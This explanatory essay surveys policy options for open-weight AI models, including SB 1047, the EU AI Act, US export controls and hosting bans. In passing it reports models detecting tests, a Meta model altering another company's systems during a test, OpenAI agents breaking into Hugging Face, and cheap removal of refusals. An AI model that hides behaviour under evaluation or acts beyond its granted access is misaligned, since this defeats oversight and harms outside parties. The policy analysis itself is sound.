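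In July 2024 a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. Its study, which President Biden had requested in an executive order the previous October, found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. The agency wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and to be ready to act if the danger grew. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CAISI's tests of Chinese models now provide some of the evidence, but the government has not published a threshold that would trigger restrictions.

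Others would put open and closed models through the same tests, as Amodei proposed in July 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, goes further, saying that governments should ban a model that fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would draw the line at weapons of mass destruction, calling it "irresponsible" to publish a model that can create them. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote it, now runs AI at Meta, which signed the industry letter in favour of open weights.

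| Rule | Backed or tried by | What would happen to a new open model that is very good at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| No special limits | Howard, Ramaswamy and Perault | The developer publishes it, and the law punishes people who misuse it |
| Monitoring | NTIA in 2024 | Officials study it and consider restricting later models |
| The same tests for open and closed models | Amodei, MacCarthy | MacCarthy would ban it if it failed; Amodei didn't say |
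| A fixed delay before publication | Z.ai, voluntarily | Defenders use it for some weeks or months, then anyone can |
| Limits on chips or hosting | Amodei (chips), MacCarthy (hosting) | A Chinese developer takes longer to train it, or cloud companies may not run it |
| A ban above a threshold | *Superintelligence Strategy* | The developer keeps the weights private if the model is over the threshold |

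A fixed delay before a model's weights are released is modeled on a practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after an agreed period, often 90 days. An AI developer would first offer a new model through its own service, so that defenders could use it to find and repair flaws. Setting the length in advance would keep officials and lobbyists from prolonging the process. But if testers discovered something alarming in the last week, the weights would still come out on schedule unless the law allowed an extension.

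Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. That is long enough for a browser maker that releases weekly updates, but a hospital might need months. If defence in biology takes years, as Amodei believes, no delay a company would accept is long enough.

Tests and bans also need a threshold. A law can base it on the computing power used in training, which a developer knows before starting, or on what the finished model can do. Ability is what matters, but it is harder to measure, and models increasingly detect tests.

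### California's SB 1047

California's legislature used computing power and cost to decide which models to regulate. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors, report safety incidents and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

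Most open-source developers had no models near that size. But many built on models from Meta, which might stop publishing them if it were held responsible for what strangers did with altered copies. The early drafts also seemed to require developers to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled, which nobody can do after publishing the weights.

Amendments to the bill limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. They also made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, and used enough computing power, responsible for the result. But removing a model's refusals can cost only a few thousand dollars, so the original developer would still have been responsible for taking reasonable care against the alteration that safety advocates feared most. Safety advocates saw this as the purpose of the bill, since they thought a developer who knows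 its model can be turned into a weapon so cheaply should think hard before publishing it. Open-source developers objected that the bill would hold a company like Meta responsible for a crime someone else committed.

In August the legislature made further changes, many of them in response to Anthropic. It dropped a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and it narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who thought it would hurt academic and open-source work. OpenAI and Google were two of the three main sellers of closed models, so it is hard to see the bill as a plan by closed companies to shut out open competitors.

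Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. Narrow biological design tools that anyone can already download partly support his point about size, but they are as much a reason for a broader law as for a veto. Newsom did not base the veto on altered copies, so it did not settle the dispute over them.

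A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, whether their models are open or closed, but doesn't order them to withhold a dangerous model.

### Europe: lighter duties up to a threshold

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of its requirements. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators and explain the model to businesses that build on it, unless they release it as open source under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that require certain commercial users to agree to separate terms, so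 Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify.

Open-source developers lose this concession when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. By a common rule of thumb, training on each token of text takes about six operations for each weight the model uses. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model.

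Above the threshold, developers of both open and closed models must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to publish. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which hardly anyone on r/LocalLLaMA could manage. Even then, the duties cover only the changes.

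These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open model would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

### Washington reviews closed models and exempts open ones

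American federal review of frontier models began with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing for publishing or releasing a model, and it doesn't mention open weights.

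The exemption for open models emerged in August, when the White House showed technology companies its framework for these reviews. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might review open models later if they made a breakthrough. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, might count as such a breakthrough.

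MacCarthy thinks the industry's campaign against a ban succeeded too well, because it also won open models an exemption from testing. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing them would exempt the model from a review that a closed version might have had to undergo, even though Meta could no longer withdraw it if something went wrong.

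Developers can test the version of an open model that an attacker would make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because attackers will strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. His answer is weak, since the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the account.

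Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still secret in mid-October. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up that expected the exemption to last could build an unusually capable open model and then be reviewed under a standard it had never seen.

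### What a government can reach once weights are public

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or knowledge abroad. American rules generally don't cover information that anyone can already obtain. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes how the Biden administration's January 2025 rule controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

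The US government can still stop a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No American order could have shut off GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights that month.

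Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, because developers need huge numbers of them to train a frontier model. Under the existing limits, Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes that loophole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule could delay the next Kimi model, but it doesn't restrict copies of the current one.

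The government could also act against the developers. In July officials threatened to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to deal with. They had not done so by October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A listing would make it harder for Moonshot AI to buy American technology, but it would not by itself stop Americans from downloading the company's weights.

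MacCarthy would enforce a ban through the companies that store and run models. Someone who wants a banned model has to find the files on a site like Hugging Face or rent it from a cloud company, and American law can reach both. He expects a ban to push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary businesses wouldn't use them. He accepts that determined criminals would still break the law, but points out that governments ban guns and child pornography anyway. Stout, who opposes most restrictions on open models, also focuses on the companies that provide access.

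A ban on hosting would work best against the largest models. Kimi K3 needs a server with eight data-centre processors, which few criminals own, so cloud companies could make it much harder for them to use by refusing to run it. However, GLM-5.2 can run on four small desktop computers, and hosts would have trouble recognising a banned model that somebody had altered and renamed. Each ban would also become less effective as developers fit the same ability into smaller models, while clinics and start-ups would comply from the start.

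An American ban might also be unconstitutional. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the source code of an encryption program was speech, in a case brought by a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish it. Nobody can read weights the way they read code, however, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Vagle recommends including free speech protections in any licensing system in case they are.

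### When another country publishes

An American limit on releasing open-weight models would delay attackers only if an American company would otherwise have published a better model than any foreign open one. In November, several Chinese open-weight models ranked above the best American one, so a rule covering only American developers would have kept almost nothing from attackers that month. The rule would matter much more if OpenAI or Google decided to publish a model close to its best.

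Such a rule could also cause problems abroad. Universities and governments that can't afford to build a frontier model will still want one they can adapt, and according to an article in Just Security, they will turn to Chinese models if American ones disappear. According to another Just Security article, export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home.

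Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to domestic developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay only when the models are delivered. Hedlin argues that Beijing would take proposals for joint safety standards more seriously if they also restricted leading American open models. But the plan depends on safeguards that still work after a model is released, and nobody yet knows how to build such safeguards against the model's use for hacking.

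*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026) proposes a trade. The leading laboratories would get the protection from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators had found them safe enough. Most rules in this debate would restrict publication, but this one would require it. The laboratories might not accept these terms, since they already keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

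MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States, wherever it comes from, to pass a safety review, and would use that requirement as leverage in talks with China. The requirement could sway a developer like Zhipu, which wants American customers, but it would have less effect on one that earns nothing from Americans who download its models.

### Should safety advocates wait for a smaller disaster?

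Scott Alexander thinks safety advocates should not spend any effort fighting open weights. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public hates paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly, or even too strongly, once one has begun. Campaigning in advance is slow and unpopular, so advocates should save it for dangers where the first warning would come too late. He includes AI takeover among these because a hostile superintelligence would hide its plans until it was ready, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years.

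He expects misuse of open models to give more warning. If criminals use them for hacking, he thinks companies will lose billions of dollars and governments will step in long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but most bioterrorists have been bad at it. The median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks that even two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax campaign would make a government "go into panic mode and ban everything".

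So he wants safety advocates to state their prediction honestly and take no action. He thinks the companies and researchers who favour open weights are too strong to beat in advance, and that the benefits they hope for are large enough that they deserve the chance to prove him wrong.

Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI might go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand before anyone attempts one. This argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose, as an invented example, that somebody makes a serious attempt once every two years on average. Getting from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine more doublings.

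| Time for each doubling | Length of the warning period | Chance of no attempt | Chance of no attempt if AI doubles their frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years | 22% | 5% |
| 2 months | 18 months | 47% | 22% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 69% | 47% |

Alexander's first reply is that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. The last column shows that this makes a warning much more likely if progress is slow, but if effectiveness doubles every month, there is still nearly an even chance of no warning. His second reply is that hacking alone will get people's attention.

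Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that attention would lead to the right response. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the White House completed a framework that exempted open models. The House chairmen described how an attacker had reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks, then recommended building better American open-weight models. Neither incident was the billion-dollar disaster Alexander has in mind, and closed models carried out the Hugging Face attack. But both show that officials can respond to a warning without limiting open release.

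A warning might also come too late or go unrecognised. If it takes a year in total for attackers to learn to use a model and for a government to pass a law, developers will have published several stronger models by then, and a ban can't recall them. Investigators may also not learn that an attacker used an open model.

Alexander allows safety advocates to support policies that are good for other reasons and happen to restrict open models, as long as they admit the restriction. Mandatory testing of every frontier model would meet that condition, so his argument is much stronger against campaigning for a ban than against asking for tests. Open-source developers also have reason to want a narrow rule before any disaster, because a legislature frightened by one would probably write a much broader rule.

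### What the public and the experts say

Surveys offer lawmakers little guidance on open release. In a poll reported by WWNC's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (June 2026), 68% of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced AI models. That suggests testing would be popular, but it doesn't show whether people would want to exempt open models or would accept losing access to one that failed the review.

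The expert evidence is thin too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a poll on the website YouCongress in which AI experts were split on whether to ban future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". The question covered only models with that capability, so disagreement about whether open models are dangerous can't fully explain the split. Some experts may have doubted that a ban would work, or read "can be used" broadly enough to cover a search engine.

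### What would change their minds

Among open-source researchers, Lambert has come closest to saying what would change his mind. He has called hacking a possible red line, and the Firefox attacks made him nervous. A series of costly break-ins by criminals whom closed services had refused to help would probably shift his view further. Howard relies on well-meaning users to stop malicious ones, so a realistic exercise in which well-equipped defenders kept losing would count against his position.

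Safety advocates who mainly fear misuse should worry less if skilled teams with realistic budgets could not restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a large model's training data, or if novices in a laboratory did no better with an unrestricted model than with a search engine. If hacking models were widely available for a few years and serious attacks did not rise, that would also be good evidence, but only about models of that strength. None of these findings would reassure someone whose main fear is an AI that escapes human control.

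Andreessen should revise his argument about lives lost to delay if somebody can show that a short period of testing would probably save more lives than the delay would lose. It is harder to say what would persuade Jezos and bayeslord, who distrust regulators' predictions in general, but Europe will provide some evidence on their practical claim that regulation reduces experimentation. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 already denied people and companies based in the European Union the rights to the versions that handle images, and Meta had earlier blamed the region's unpredictable regulation for such a decision. Accelerationists will have a stronger case against mandatory testing if more developers keep their open models out of Europe now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act, and a weaker one if the models keep arriving on time.
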